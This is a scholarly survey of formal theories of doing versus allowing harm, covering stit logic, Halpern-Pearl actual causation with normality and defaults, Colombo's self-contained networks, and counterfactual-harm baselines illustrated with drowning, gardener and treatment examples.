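Suppose the bystander can either try to rescue the stranger or stand by. If the stranger drowns on every history in which the bystander stands by, and survives on at least one in which he attempts a rescue, then standing by meets both conditions for seeing to it that the stranger drowns, just as holding the stranger's head under would.

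If we add one history in which the bystander stands by and the current carries the stranger onto a sandbank, standing by no longer guarantees the death. The bystander therefore does not see to it, even on the histories where the stranger drowns. But a man who holds the stranger under and drowns him does not see to the death either if the stranger had any chance of breaking free, whether one in a million or one in two. The operator requires the agent's choice to guarantee the outcome, whether the agent does the harm or allows it.

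It also gives some people too much credit for doing no harm. If a swimmer is safe unless the only person nearby attacks her, that person counts as seeing to it that she lives just by leaving her alone.

If two bystanders could each pull the stranger out, neither guarantees the death by standing by, because the other might still act, so only the two together see to it. *In the realm of agents* (Belnap and Perloff, 1993) proves that one agent can never see to it that another agent sees to something. A kidnapper can see to it that his victim misses an appointment, but a queen who orders a soldier to fetch her jewels sees to it only that he is obliged to fetch them. By the same reasoning, someone who hires a killer doesn't see to the killing. Bennett pointed out that nobody thinks hiring a killer is an excuse, so a program that used this operator to assign blame would need a separate rule for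 orders and requests.

### Refraining

The operator can apply to a sentence about the agent's own inaction. Belnap and Perloff define refraining from seeing to *Q* as seeing to it that one does not see to it that *Q*:

[*a* stit: ¬[*a* stit: *Q*]]

Refraining from seeing to *Q* is more than not seeing to *Q*. You did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, as Belnap remarks, but you did not see to that failure either, so you did not refrain. A bystander who could certainly have pulled the stranger out refrains from saving him, while somebody in another town just doesn't save him. Deontic logicians, who study obligation and permission, still use this analysis. *The Varieties of Ought-Implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic* (2026) applies it to refraining from one's duty.

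On Georg Henrik von Wright's simpler account, an agent refrains from something if he is able to do it and does not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inaction versus Refraining/Forebearing*, the two accounts are provably equivalent in some frameworks, including Horty's. In those frameworks, "able" has to mean able to guarantee the result. So a bystander who can only throw a rope that might miss can refrain from throwing it, but he can't refrain from saving the stranger.

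Here is how the two operators apply to five cases in which the victim drowns.

| What the agent does | Sees to the death? | Refrains from seeing to survival? |
|---|---|---|
| Holds an otherwise safe swimmer under, with no chance of escape | Yes | Yes |
| Holds an otherwise safe swimmer under, who might have broken free | No | Yes |
| Stands by, when a rescue would certainly have worked and nothing else could | Yes | Yes |
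| Stands by, when a rescue would certainly have worked and the current might have | No | Yes |
| Stands by, when the only hope was a rope that might have missed | Yes | No |

Holding someone underwater and standing by give the same pair of results, so combining the operators does not distinguish doing from allowing.

Refraining is more useful for stating duties. Belnap and Perloff conjecture that a ban on seeing to *Q* is equivalent to an obligation to refrain from seeing to *Q*. The ban is not generally equivalent to an obligation to see to it that *Q* is false. A ban on seeing to the stranger's death can therefore be weaker than a duty to see to it that he lives. Suppose the bystander could hold the stranger under, rescue him or stand by, in which case the current might save him. If the bystander stands by, he obeys the ban but breaches the duty. The doctrine of doing and allowing requires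 a distinction close to this one.

However, it works only because the current might save the stranger. If he will certainly drown without help, an agent who stands by sees to his death, so the ban requires the agent to rescue him. In a model without chance or other agents, a ban on seeing to deaths becomes a duty to prevent every death that the agent can prevent.

Belnap also shows that refraining from refraining from something amounts to doing it, unless the agent makes infinitely many choices in a finite time. So forbidding an agent to refrain from helping is the same as obliging it to help.

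Recent work on group decisions uses ideas similar to the two columns of the table. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) counts an agent as responsible for an outcome if the agent had an action that would have prevented it whatever anyone else did. In its example, a lorry driver who hits the car in front at a yellow light is not responsible, because braking could not have prevented the collision. *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making* (2026) compares this with responsibility for "seeing to harm", which falls on whoever removes the last possibility of a harmless outcome. In a sequence of choices, at most one agent can do that, but several may have passed up a sure way to prevent the harm. The bystander with the unreliable rope is responsible for seeing to harm, but not in the first sense.

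### Knowledge and grades of guilt

Belnap's definitions leave out the agent's intentions, and under them an agent can see to something without knowing it. Broersen's *Deontic Epistemic stit Logic Distinguishing Modes of 'Mens Rea'* (2009) adds knowledge in order to represent the criminal law's grades of *mens rea*, or guilty mind. American law distinguishes acting purposefully, knowingly, recklessly and negligently, and also has strict liability, where the person's state of mind is irrelevant.

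In Broersen's example, a traveller with a fatal contagious disease sits next to someone on a train and infects him. The traveller sees to the infection and could have sat elsewhere, but he does not know he is ill. Broersen concludes that the traveller has not committed a guilty act, because acting voluntarily requires some knowledge of what one is doing.

An agent knowingly sees to φ if its choice guarantees φ in every situation it cannot tell apart from the actual one. Broersen then defines a duty by which choices lead to a violation. Let φ be the lawful outcome, for example that the passenger stays healthy. [*a*]φ means "*a*'s choice guarantees φ", and K means "*a* knows that".

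| Grade of guilt | Violation if | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | ¬[*a*]φ | The agent does not guarantee φ |
| Recklessly | ¬K[*a*]φ | The agent does not knowingly guarantee φ |
| Between recklessly and knowingly | K¬[*a*]φ | The agent knows that it is not guaranteeing φ |
| Knowingly | K[*a*]¬φ | The agent knowingly guarantees that φ is false |

The formula for recklessness seems too broad. The traveller did not guarantee that the passenger stayed healthy, so he did not knowingly guarantee it, and he counts as reckless under the formula even though he had no idea there was a risk. Every choice that breaches the strict duty also breaches the reckless one, although Broersen describes strict liability as the grade that allows the fewest excuses. Recklessness in law involves being aware of a risk and taking it anyway, which fits K¬[*a*]φ better. A bystander who stays on the bank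 and hopes that the current will save the stranger meets that condition, but he meets the condition for "knowingly" only if he knows that the stranger will drown.

Lorini, Longin and Mayor (2014), in *A logical analysis of responsibility attribution*, separate what agents know at three times: before they choose, after they choose but before they learn what others chose, and after all the choices are public. They use these distinctions to analyse guilt, pride, moral approval and disapproval, for groups as well as individuals. The timing would matter if, for example, two bystanders each knew that he was not going to help but expected the other to, and found out only afterwards that nobody did.

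Broersen left out acting purposefully because his logic has no goals or intentions. *A Stit Logic of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2022) added operators for belief and intention. *A Logic-Based Analysis of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023) combined agency, knowledge, intention and obligation to characterize Broersen's causal, informational and motivational categories of responsibility. These logics treat intention as a separate attitude, as belief-desire-intention logics do.

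### The missing counterfactuals

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner criticize Lorini, Longin and Mayor's approach because stit logic has no counterfactuals, and they expect it to have trouble with standard examples of causation. The basic logic can express what *might* have happened on another history, but not what *would* have happened.

In the case of Suzy and Billy, suppose Billy is free to throw or not if Suzy holds back. Then Suzy sees to it that the bottle shatters, because it shatters on every history where she throws and survives on one where neither of them does. But if Billy is certain to throw whenever Suzy doesn't, the bottle shatters on every history, so by the definition Suzy does not see to it, although her rock broke the bottle. Likewise, the assassin Sassan would not see to his victim's death if his backup, Baxter, were certain to shoot whenever Sassan didn't. Halpern's definition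 of actual cause does count Suzy's throw as a cause of the shattering.

Logicians have tried to repair this in several ways. *Causal Agency and Responsibility* (Baltag, Canavotto and Smets, 2021) adds types of action to stit logic, and a relation that records when one type opposes another. It uses these to test for potential and actual causation, partly by considering an action's expected result. With types, a model can at least represent "hold under" and "stand by" as different kinds of action, even when both guarantee the same death. The modeller would presumably still have to say which one counts as allowing.

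Lorini's more recent work moves away from stit. *A Non-Interventionist Approach to Causal Reasoning based on Lewisian Counterfactuals* (Aguilera-Ventura, Liu and colleagues, including Lorini, 2025) proves that ordinary "if it were so" conditionals can express Halpern's definition of actual cause without interventions. Its models contain facts and a list of causal rules, and a conditional is true if its consequence holds in all the closest situations where its condition holds. A situation is closer if it keeps more of the actual rules and facts. In the paper's example, pressing a key makes a video game character jump. If the player had pressed the key, the character *might* have jumped, because the closest situations can include one where the key has lost its function. If the player had pressed it and the rule had stayed in place, the character *would* have jumped. The paper's formal language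 has no operator for agency.

*A discrete-time temporal deontic STIT logic based on interpreted systems* (Rong and Ding, 2025) adds time and obligation to stit logic so that it can express legal ideas such as a duty that persists until someone fulfils it. Rong and Ding prove that their logic is decidable, so a program can always work out whether a formula is valid. They do not add counterfactuals.

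*Choice-Driven Counterfactuals* (Canavotto and Pacuit, 2022) is the most direct reply to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner. It adds counterfactuals to stit logic. In this logic, what would have happened if one agent had chosen differently depends on assumptions about how the other agents would normally choose, though agents can deviate from those assumptions. For example, if Suzy had not thrown, the bottle would still have shattered if Billy's default is to throw when she does not, but it would have survived if his default is to lose his nerve.

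## Causal models with default and normal values

Canavotto and Pacuit had to specify what Billy would normally do before their logic could determine what would have happened without Suzy's throw. Causal models also need information about what is normal, because without it they count far too many omissions as causes.

Suppose a couple hire a gardener to water a plant while they are away in hot weather. The gardener stays at home and the plant dies. The Queen of England did not water it either. Let *G* be 1 if the gardener waters the plant, *Q* be 1 if the Queen does, and *D* be 1 if the plant dies:

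*D* = (1 − *G*) × (1 − *Q*)

Here *G* = 0 and *Q* = 0, so *D* = 1. Setting *G* to 1 changes *D* to 0, so by the but-for test the gardener's omission caused the plant's death. Setting *Q* to 1 has the same effect, so by the same test the Queen's omission also caused it, as did the omission of everyone else who could have watered the plant.

*Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) describes a hospital with 100 doctors, only one of whom is assigned to treat a patient called Billy. That doctor forgets, and Billy is still ill the next day. If the model has a variable for each doctor, all 100 omissions are causes of his still being ill. The modeller could leave out the other 99 doctors, but the model may need them if they are treating other patients. Leaving them out also means deciding in advance whose omissions matter, which the test for causation was supposed to determine.

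### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The but-for test also misses some causes, such as Suzy's throw when Billy is ready to throw instead. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published the best-known fix, a definition of actual cause, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern simplified it in 2015. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) still calls these definitions the most influential account of actual causality.

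In the 2015 version, *X* = *x* is an actual cause of an outcome φ, given a model and its exogenous values, if it meets three conditions:

1. *X* = *x* and φ both actually happened.
2. There is a set *W* of variables and an alternative value *x*′ such that φ does not happen if we set *X* to *x*′ and hold every variable in *W* at its actual value. In symbols, [*X* ← *x*′, *W* ← *w*]¬φ, where *w* stands for the actual values.
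3. No smaller part of *X* = *x* meets the first two conditions.

*X* can stand for several variables at once, and the third condition excludes irrelevant ones. Without it, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire. If *W* is empty, the second condition is the but-for test.

In Halpern's version of the rock-throwing case, both children throw and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model contains only the two throws and the bottle, Suzy and Billy are interchangeable. So he adds a variable for each rock hitting the bottle. *ST* and *BT* are the throws, *SH* and *BH* are the hits, and *BS* is the bottle shattering:

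*SH* = *ST*  *BH* = *BT* × (1 − *SH*)  *BS* = max(*SH*, *BH*)

Every variable is 1 except *BH*, because Billy's rock arrived too late to hit an intact bottle. If we hold *BH* at 0 and set *ST* to 0, neither rock hits and the bottle survives, so Suzy's throw was a cause. If we set *BT* to 0 instead, Suzy's rock still hits and the bottle shatters, whichever other variables we hold at their actual values, so Billy's throw was not a cause.

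The same procedure works for the assassin Sassan and his backup, Baxter. Baxter did not shoot. If we hold that fixed and remove Sassan's shot, Victim lives. The tests in which Sassan is absent or unconscious failed because Baxter would then have shot Victim.

The 2001 and 2005 versions also allowed the tester to set variables in *W* to values they did not actually have, for example by supposing that Billy never threw. These versions needed an extra condition to stop Billy's throw from counting as a cause when the tester supposes that Suzy never threw. Roughly, the outcome must still happen with the cause in place when other variables go back to their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition. If Suzy doesn't throw, his throw seems to shatter the bottle, but putting *BH* back to its actual value of 0 leaves the bottle whole.

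Mark Hopkins and Pearl found a case that the 2001 version got wrong. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B fires it, or if C shoots him. A loads the gun, B doesn't fire, and C shoots the prisoner dead. The 2001 version counted A's loading the gun as a cause of the death, because it allowed the supposition that B fired and C did not. The 2005 version blocks this with a stricter extra condition. The 2015 version needs no extra condition, because it always keeps the variables in *W* at their actual values.

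The 2015 version does have a drawback. If lightning and an arsonist's match would each have burned down the forest on its own, only the pair is a cause under that version, and each is "part of a cause". Under the earlier versions, each is a cause.

Researchers still build on the definition. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) tests its method on the Suzy and Billy example, and *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) generalizes the 2015 version. But Halpern proves that any single event that passes the but-for test is a cause under all three versions, so the definition still counts the Queen's omission as a cause of the plant's death.

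### Ranking situations by how normal they are

*Graded Causation and Defaults* (Halpern and Hitchcock 2015) adds a normality ordering to causal models. A "world" is a complete assignment of values to the endogenous variables, and *s* ≽ *s*′ means that world *s* is at least as normal as world *s*′. "Normal" covers both what usually happens and what is supposed to happen, including moral rules, laws, office policies and the proper working of hearts and engines. As a rule of thumb, one world is more normal than another if some variables take more typical values and none take less typical ones. If each world is more typical in some respect, neither ranks above the other unless there is a special reason.

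A test counts *X* = *x* as a cause only if there is a world in which *X* is different and the outcome does not happen. Halpern and Hitchcock call such a world a witness. Their new clause requires the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. They took the idea from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller, who observed that when people imagine an event not happening, they tend to change something exceptional about it rather than something routine.

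For the plant, watering is typical for the gardener, who took the job, and not watering is typical for the Queen.

| World | Gardener | Queen | Plant | Compared with what happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | Stays at home | Stays at home | Dies | |
| Witness against the gardener | Waters | Stays at home | Lives | More normal |
| Witness against the Queen | Stays at home | Waters | Lives | Less normal |

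The gardener's omission therefore remains a cause, but the Queen's is no longer one. For the hospital example, Halpern had ranked worlds by number, with higher ranks for less normal worlds. The actual world, where nobody treats Billy although one doctor should, has rank 2. The world where the assigned doctor treats him has rank 1, and any world where one of the other doctors does has rank 3. So only the assigned doctor's omission counts as a cause.

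The ordering also ranks causes, since a cause with a more normal witness is a better cause. Halpern and Hitchcock use this to represent a disagreement among philosophers. In their example, flowers die in hot weather and a neighbour does not water them. The philosophers all accept the same equation but disagree about how to rank the world where the neighbour waters the flowers.

| View of omissions | The world where the neighbour waters | Result |
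|---|---|---|
| Never causes (Beebee, Moore) | Less normal than what happened | Only the weather is a cause |
| Secondary causes (Dowe, Hall) | At least as normal as what happened, but well below a world with cool weather | Both are causes, and the weather is the better one |
| Genuine causes (Lewis, Schaffer) | As normal as a world with cool weather, or nearly | Both are causes, about equally |
| Causes only where there was a norm (McGrath) | Depends on whether the neighbour had promised or was expected to water | Depends on the same thing |

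Halpern and Hitchcock regard this flexibility as an advantage, but a modeller has to choose a view of omissions before the formalism can yield a result for the neighbour.

The ordering can also correct for an odd choice of variables. An engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left, but the tracks rejoin and the train arrives anyway. If the model has one variable for which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause of the arrival. If it has a separate variable for each track, we can hold "the train is on the left track" at its actual value of 0 and unflip the switch. The train is then on neither track and never arrives, so the flip counts as a cause. But a world where the switch points left and the train does not go left is less normal than what happened, so under the new clause the flip is not a cause.

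### Situations that share their equations

The strongest evidence for defaults comes from pairs of cases with the same equations and different causal verdicts. McDonald, in *Essential Structure for Causal Models*, gives a clear pair. In one case, Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a window at the same moment, and either would have shattered it. In the other, an assassin decides at the last minute not to poison a king's coffee, and a bodyguard, who compulsively adds an antidote every morning, has already added it. The king survives. Let *X* be 1 if Suzy throws, or if the assassin refrains. Let *Y* be 1 if Billy throws, or if the bodyguard adds the antidote. Let *Z* be 1 if the window shatters, or if the king survives. In both cases

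*Z* = max(*X*, *Y*)

and all three variables are 1. Any rule that uses only the equations and the actual values must treat Billy's throw and the antidote alike. Yet it is natural to call Billy's throw a cause of the shattering, and the antidote seems to have done nothing. The 2015 definition makes each of them part of a cause.

A normality ordering distinguishes the two cases. If people typically put neither poison nor antidote in coffee, the witness for the antidote is a world with poison and no antidote. That world is more typical than the actual one in lacking the antidote but less typical in containing poison, so neither ranks above the other and the antidote is not a cause. The witness for the rocks is a world where neither child throws, which is more normal than one where both do, so the throws count as causes.

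In another pair, an assassin poisons a drink while a backup stands by to do it if he doesn't, and the victim dies. The poisoning clearly caused the death. In the matching case, an assistant bodyguard who wants a promotion puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. A friend then adds poison, which the antidote neutralizes, but would not have added it without the antidote. The two cases have the same equations once the variables are relabelled, but many people deny that the antidote caused the victim's survival, because it also led to the poisoning.

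Halpern and Hitchcock's rule of thumb gives the wrong result for the promotion plot. Leaving out the antidote while keeping the poison looks more normal than what happened, so the antidote counts as a cause. They therefore rank the ways the friend's behaviour could depend on the assistant's. Never adding poison is the most typical, adding it only after the antidote comes next, and adding it regardless is the least typical. The witness, in which there is poison but no antidote, involves the least typical behaviour, so it no longer ranks above the actual world. The new ranking is sensible, but a modeller who already knows the verdict can probably find a sensible ranking to match it.

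### Default and deviant states

In *Structural Equations and Causation* (2007), Ned Hall attaches the extra information to individual variables rather than whole worlds. Each variable has a default state, and its other states are deviant. When the but-for test fails to find a cause, Hall looks for a variation on the situation in which every variable has its actual or default value, the cause and effect still occur, and the effect depends on the cause.

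Suzy's throw passes the test if we suppose that Billy did not throw, which is his default. Billy's throw fails because we would have to suppose that Suzy did not throw, and then Billy's rock would hit the bottle, which is neither what happened nor a default. The king's antidote also fails, because his survival depends on it only if the assassin adds poison, which is neither what happened nor the default.

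Dmitri Gallow's *A Model-Invariant Theory of Causation* (2021) also uses default and deviant states. Gallow wanted a theory whose verdicts do not change when someone removes an inessential variable from the model, and concluded that a cause transmits deviant behaviour to its effect. On this view, the gardener presumably caused the plant's death only if staying at home counts as deviant.

In *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Hitchcock (2007) treats a variable's default value as the one we would expect if we knew of no intervening causes. Often it is a state that persists by itself. For human action, staying still is normally the default and voluntary movement is deviant. Defaults can depend on the starting point and on the level of analysis. We expect a living person to stay alive, but in the story of Jesus raising Lazarus, the default is that Lazarus stays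 dead. A physiologist, who knows how much work it takes to keep a body going, might treat death as the default for everyone.

Hitchcock then defines a self-contained network. The network from *X* to *Y* consists of *X*, *Y* and every variable on a path between them. It is self-contained if, when everything outside it keeps its actual value, each variable in it takes its default value whenever the variables that feed into it from inside the network take theirs. Any deviant value in the network can then be explained from within the network.

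Suppose an assassin poisons Victim's coffee and a bodyguard withholds the antidote. Let *A* be 1 if the assassin adds poison, *B* be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and *D* be 1 if Victim dies, so that *D* = *A* × (1 − *B*). All three defaults are 0. The network from the assassin to the death is self-contained because returning *A* to its default also returns *D* to its default. The network from the bodyguard to the death is not self-contained, because *B* is already at its default and Victim still dies. Someone told only that the bodyguard withheld the antidote would want to know why Victim needed it.

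Hitchcock's main claim is that in a self-contained network, people are strongly inclined to call *X* a cause of *Y* exactly when *Y* would have been different without *X*. Outside such networks, he calls the dependence "parasitic" and leaves open whether it is causation. This separates the assassin with a backup from the promotion plot. The plot's network is self-contained because without the antidote there would be no poison. Victim would have survived either way, so the antidote is not a cause. The network in the backup case is not self-contained, because without the assassin's poison, the backup would act.

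### Doing and allowing as two kinds of network

Colombo uses this to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. An agent does harm if the harm depends on the agent's behaviour through a self-contained network, and allows it if the network is not self-contained.

The test gives the right answers for the drowning case. The equation is *D* = *P* for the bystander who can hold the stranger under, and *D* = 1 − *R* for the one who can rescue him. These equations alone don't distinguish doing harm from allowing it, so the test also uses default values, which here are not holding, not rescuing and staying alive. When *P* is 0, the stranger lives, so the network is self-contained and holding him under is doing harm. When *R* is 0, he dies, so the network is not self-contained and standing by is allowing harm.

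The Sassan case is harder because Baxter would have fired if Sassan had not. The death therefore does not depend on Sassan, and he counts as neither doing nor allowing the harm. Colombo borrows the solution of holding fixed that Baxter, the backup, does not fire, so that Sassan's shot counts as doing harm. Colombo accepts that more complicated backup cases remain unsolved.

Without a further rule, the Queen would count as allowing the plant's death, because the death depends on her through a network that is not self-contained. Colombo therefore adds that an omission counts as allowing only if it is deviant. Otherwise it is a background condition, like the oxygen in a fire. In Colombo's version of the case, a neighbour has promised to water the flowers, so watering is his default and his omission is deviant.

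But changing the neighbour's default creates a new problem. Every variable is now at its default when he waters the flowers and they live, so the network is self-contained and the model implies that he killed them by not watering them. To avoid this, Colombo makes dying the flowers' default when she tests the neighbour and living their default when she tests the Queen. She admits this solution is "not particularly elegant".

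The added rule also upsets the drowning case. These are the results of applying Colombo's definitions literally to the bystander who does not rescue the stranger:

| Default for the bystander | Default for the stranger | Is the network self-contained? | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands by | Lives | No | Background condition, like the Queen's omission |
| Stands by | Drowns | Yes | Doing |
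| Rescues | Lives | Yes | Doing |
| Rescues | Drowns | No | Allowing |

Only the last row gives the ordinary answer, and it requires the modeller to expect both that the bystander will rescue the stranger and that the stranger will drown.

One of Colombo's own examples has the same difficulty. Shelly Kagan suggested that we call something doing harm when it violates a norm. Colombo objects that a doctor who withholds an adrenaline shot from a man in shock after a bee sting breaks a strict rule of the profession but still only allows the death. Colombo's model gives this result if the man's default is to die of the sting. If his default is to live, as Victim's was when the bodyguard withheld the antidote, the model classes the doctor as doing harm.

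Colombo considers this sensitivity useful, because people's own classifications shift in the same way. In a well-known psychological experiment, participants consider a disease that threatens 600 people. One group can choose a programme that will save 200 of them, and another group can choose one under which 400 will die, which is the same outcome. Colombo suggests that "save" makes people take everyone's death as the default, so choosing the programme looks like allowing 400 deaths, while "die" makes survival the default, so the same choice looks like doing harm.

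### Where the defaults come from

The main objection to this approach is that moral norms help to set the defaults. The gardener's omission caused the plant's death because he was supposed to water it, so anyone who argues that he is to blame because he caused the death is relying on his obligation twice. The objection is more serious for the doctrine of doing and allowing, which is supposed to explain why some harms are harder to justify than others. If a modeller classifies a harm as done or allowed partly by asking what the agent ought to have done, the classification cannot then explain what the agent ought to have done. Persson and Savulescu made much the same objection to McMahan's use of ownership.

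Halpern and Hitchcock's treatment of the law shows how much moral judgement can affect the ranking of causes. In their example, Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. Halpern and Hitchcock rank carelessness as more typical than negligence, and negligence as more typical than malice. If Bob was merely careless, Anne's negligence is the better cause of the fire, but if he was malicious, his malice is. The physical events are the same in both cases, and the ranking of the causes depends on the two people's degrees of guilt.

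People seem to judge causes in this way. Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008) told participants about a philosophy department whose receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own. In practice both groups take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements, that the professor caused the problem or that the assistant did, from −3 (completely disagree) to 3 (completely agree). Average agreement was 2.2 for the professor and −1.2 for the assistant. Since both groups usually took pens, the rule seems to explain the difference better than expectations about who would take them.

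Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose (2010) repeated the experiment with a scale from 1 to 7 and added a version in which the professor was also allowed to take pens. Adding 4 to Knobe and Fraser's scores puts them on the same scale:

| | Professor caused it | Assistant caused it |
|---|---|---|
| Knobe and Fraser, professor breaks the rule | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Sytsma and colleagues, professor breaks the rule | 4.05 | 2.51 |
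| Sytsma and colleagues, both allowed | 3.0 | 3.53 |

The effect remained but was less than half as large, and the professor's score was close to the neutral midpoint of 4. When the professor had permission, his score fell and the assistant's rose, although nothing about the assistant had changed. Halpern and Hitchcock take this as evidence that people judge causes by comparing them, as a ranking by normality would predict.

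An older view in philosophy is that such judgements are mistakes, or at least are not about causation. Mill held that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and David Lewis called singling out one of them "invidious discrimination". On this view the professor and the assistant both caused the problem, but people name the one who broke the rule. The ratings might also just measure blame, since Mark Alicke found that people are more likely to say someone caused a bad outcome if they think badly of that person.

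Halpern and Hitchcock reply that the equations are objective, but that calling something an actual cause is a judgement, made after the event, about what to hold responsible. They argue that norms belong in that judgement, and that people can give reasons for or against a choice of defaults, as lawyers do. They also point out that the same factors that lead people to single out one cause distinguish cases with the same equations. But they concede that the norm must be available before the causal question comes up. The department's policy on pens meets this condition, while a norm such as "don't cause problems" does not, because nobody could tell whether the professor had broken it without first knowing whether he caused the problem.

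This suggests when the circularity is a problem. The gardener's duty comes from his contract, which anyone can read without deciding who killed the plant. A program can use duties of this kind if someone writes them down in advance. *AUDITA* (2026), a system for working out which AI agent in a group was responsible when something goes wrong, represents omissions with "duty-indexed absence variables", so that failures to act can count as causes where there was a duty to act. The bystander at the water's edge has no contract. The doctrine was supposed to help decide whether he must rescue the stranger, so a modeller who makes rescue the default has already assumed the answer.

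Colombo partly accepts the objection, granting that her model may simply build our intuitive sense of doing and allowing into the default values. People who disagree about euthanasia, for example, may set different defaults for a patient on a respirator and so disagree about whether switching it off is killing. She answers that the distinction matters morally because it combines the considerations behind such defaults, and that the model shows which ones are involved. Her answer may correctly describe how people talk, but it gives up the idea that the causal test could settle a moral dispute.

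### Models without defaults

McDonald gives three reasons to avoid defaults altogether. First, there are many kinds of norm, and nobody has a principled way to weigh them when they conflict. Second, if an office's rules about pens help determine what causes what, causation is no longer independent of our minds. Third, Thomas Blanchard and Jonathan Schaffer (2017) argue that building norms into causation does not fit human psychology very well.

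Blanchard and Schaffer instead attribute the problem to the model. A model of the king's coffee with only three variables leaves out part of the situation's essential structure. McDonald objects that they never explain which structure is essential, and proposes a rule, Evident Mediation, that requires a model to include every partially mediating variable. Roughly, such a variable carries some of one thing's influence on another, while the rest takes a different route.

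Halpern and Hitchcock mention a variable that does this job for the coffee. Let *A* be 1 if the assassin adds poison, *B* be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, *N* be 1 if the antidote neutralizes some poison, and *S* be 1 if the king survives:

*N* = *A* × *B*  *S* = max(1 − *A*, *N*)

There was no poison, so *N* = 0. Under the 2015 definition, the assassin's restraint is now a cause by itself, because the king dies if we add the poison and hold *N* at 0. The antidote is no longer part of a cause, and we get these results without deciding what is normal.

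It is hard to see how extra variables could separate the gardener from the Queen, since neither of them watered the plant. Extra variables do not obviously help with the drowning case either. Let *W* be 1 if the stranger is in deep water. The equation for the bystander who fails to rescue him becomes *D* = *W* × (1 − *R*). Holding someone under also requires water, so the equation for that case becomes *D* = *W* × *P*, and substituting *P* for 1 − *R* still makes the two equations identical.

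## Choosing a baseline: what counts as the agent doing nothing

A baseline is the course of events with which we compare an agent's choice. We can use one to distinguish the two bystanders in the drowning case, even though their equations have the same form. If the baseline is that each man stays on the bank, only the man who holds the stranger under has caused his death. If the baseline is that each man rescues the stranger, both men have caused his death.

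Computer scientists have tried several baselines, both in definitions of harm and in rules for training software agents. Some researchers compare the agent's act with a default action, and others compare the victim's outcome with the level of welfare the victim could expect. Others use the state of the world when the agent started, or the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing. These baselines need less information than a default value for every variable in a causal model, but someone still has to choose one.

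### Harm compared with a default action

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) starts with a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have an 80% survival rate, so an agent that looks only at survival rates has no reason to prefer either one. Doctors prefer treatment 1, because every patient who dies after it would also have died untreated.

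To express this preference, suppose the agent took action *a* in circumstances *x* and outcome *y* followed. Let *a*₀ be the default action, *Y*₀ the outcome it would have produced, and *U* the utility of the person affected. The harm is

*h*(*a*, *x*, *y*) = Σ P(*Y*₀ = *y*′ | *a*, *x*, *y*) · max{0, *U*(*a*₀, *x*, *y*′) − *U*(*a*, *x*, *y*)}

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *y*′ of the default action. For each outcome, the formula takes how much better off the person would have been, or zero if they would have been no better off. It then weights this by the outcome's probability, given what actually happened. Swapping the two utilities gives the formula for benefit.

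Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, so the probabilities have to come from a causal model. In an example from Richens and colleagues, patients have three independent traits. Half are robust and recover without treatment, 40% are resistant to treatment 1, and 20% are allergic to treatment 2. Treatment 1 fails only in patients who are resistant and not robust, and those patients would have died untreated as well, so the harm is 0. Patients who get treatment 2 die if they are allergic. Half of the allergic patients are robust and would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

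The expected benefits are 0.3 for treatment 1 and 0.4 for treatment 2. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which is the rise in survival from 50% to 80%. Richens and colleagues prove that benefit minus harm equals an action's expected utility minus the default's. An agent that maximizes expected utility will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal extra benefit. To make the agent more careful, Richens and colleagues subtract λ times the harm from the utility, where λ is the agent's degree of "harm aversion". If λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7.

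They applied this to a statistical model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, with a dose of zero as the default. The dose with the greatest expected improvement was 19.3 mg a day, and setting λ to 100 lowered the best dose to 17.3 mg. A doctor who accepted a 2% smaller improvement could reduce the expected harm by 90%.

A baseline also separates the agent's effects from everyone else's. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, cancel it and return the $80, or make a trade that adds $10 for certain. An assistant that dislikes variance never makes the trade, however strong the dislike. It either increases the investment or cancels it, because its objective does not distinguish losses caused by the market from losses it causes itself. If the default is to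 leave the investment alone, the trade does no harm, and an assistant with enough harm aversion makes it.

### Which routes to the outcome count

Comparing an act with a default action can fail when there is a backup cause, just as the but-for test can. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs a moment before Eve would have stolen them. Bob would have lost his clubs anyway, so the formula gives a harm of 0. Richens and colleagues therefore add a path-specific version, in which the default action changes the outcome only along chosen paths through the model and other variables keep their actual values. If we remove Alice's theft but hold fixed the fact that Eve did not rob Bob, he keeps his clubs and the harm is 1. Halpern's definition of actual cause handles Sassan and Baxter in the same way.

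The modeller has to decide which routes to include, and in two of the paper's cases this choice determines whether Alice harms Bob. In one, Bob has $2 and Alice steals $1, which stops Eve from stealing the full $2. In the other, Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who is too far away to rescue him, shoots him so that he dies painlessly. Both cases have the same equations, with outcomes worth 2, 1 and 0 to Bob. If we include every route, Alice does no harm in either case, because without her action Bob would have ended up with 0 instead of 1. If we hold Eve's inaction fixed, the harm is 2 − 1 = 1 in both.

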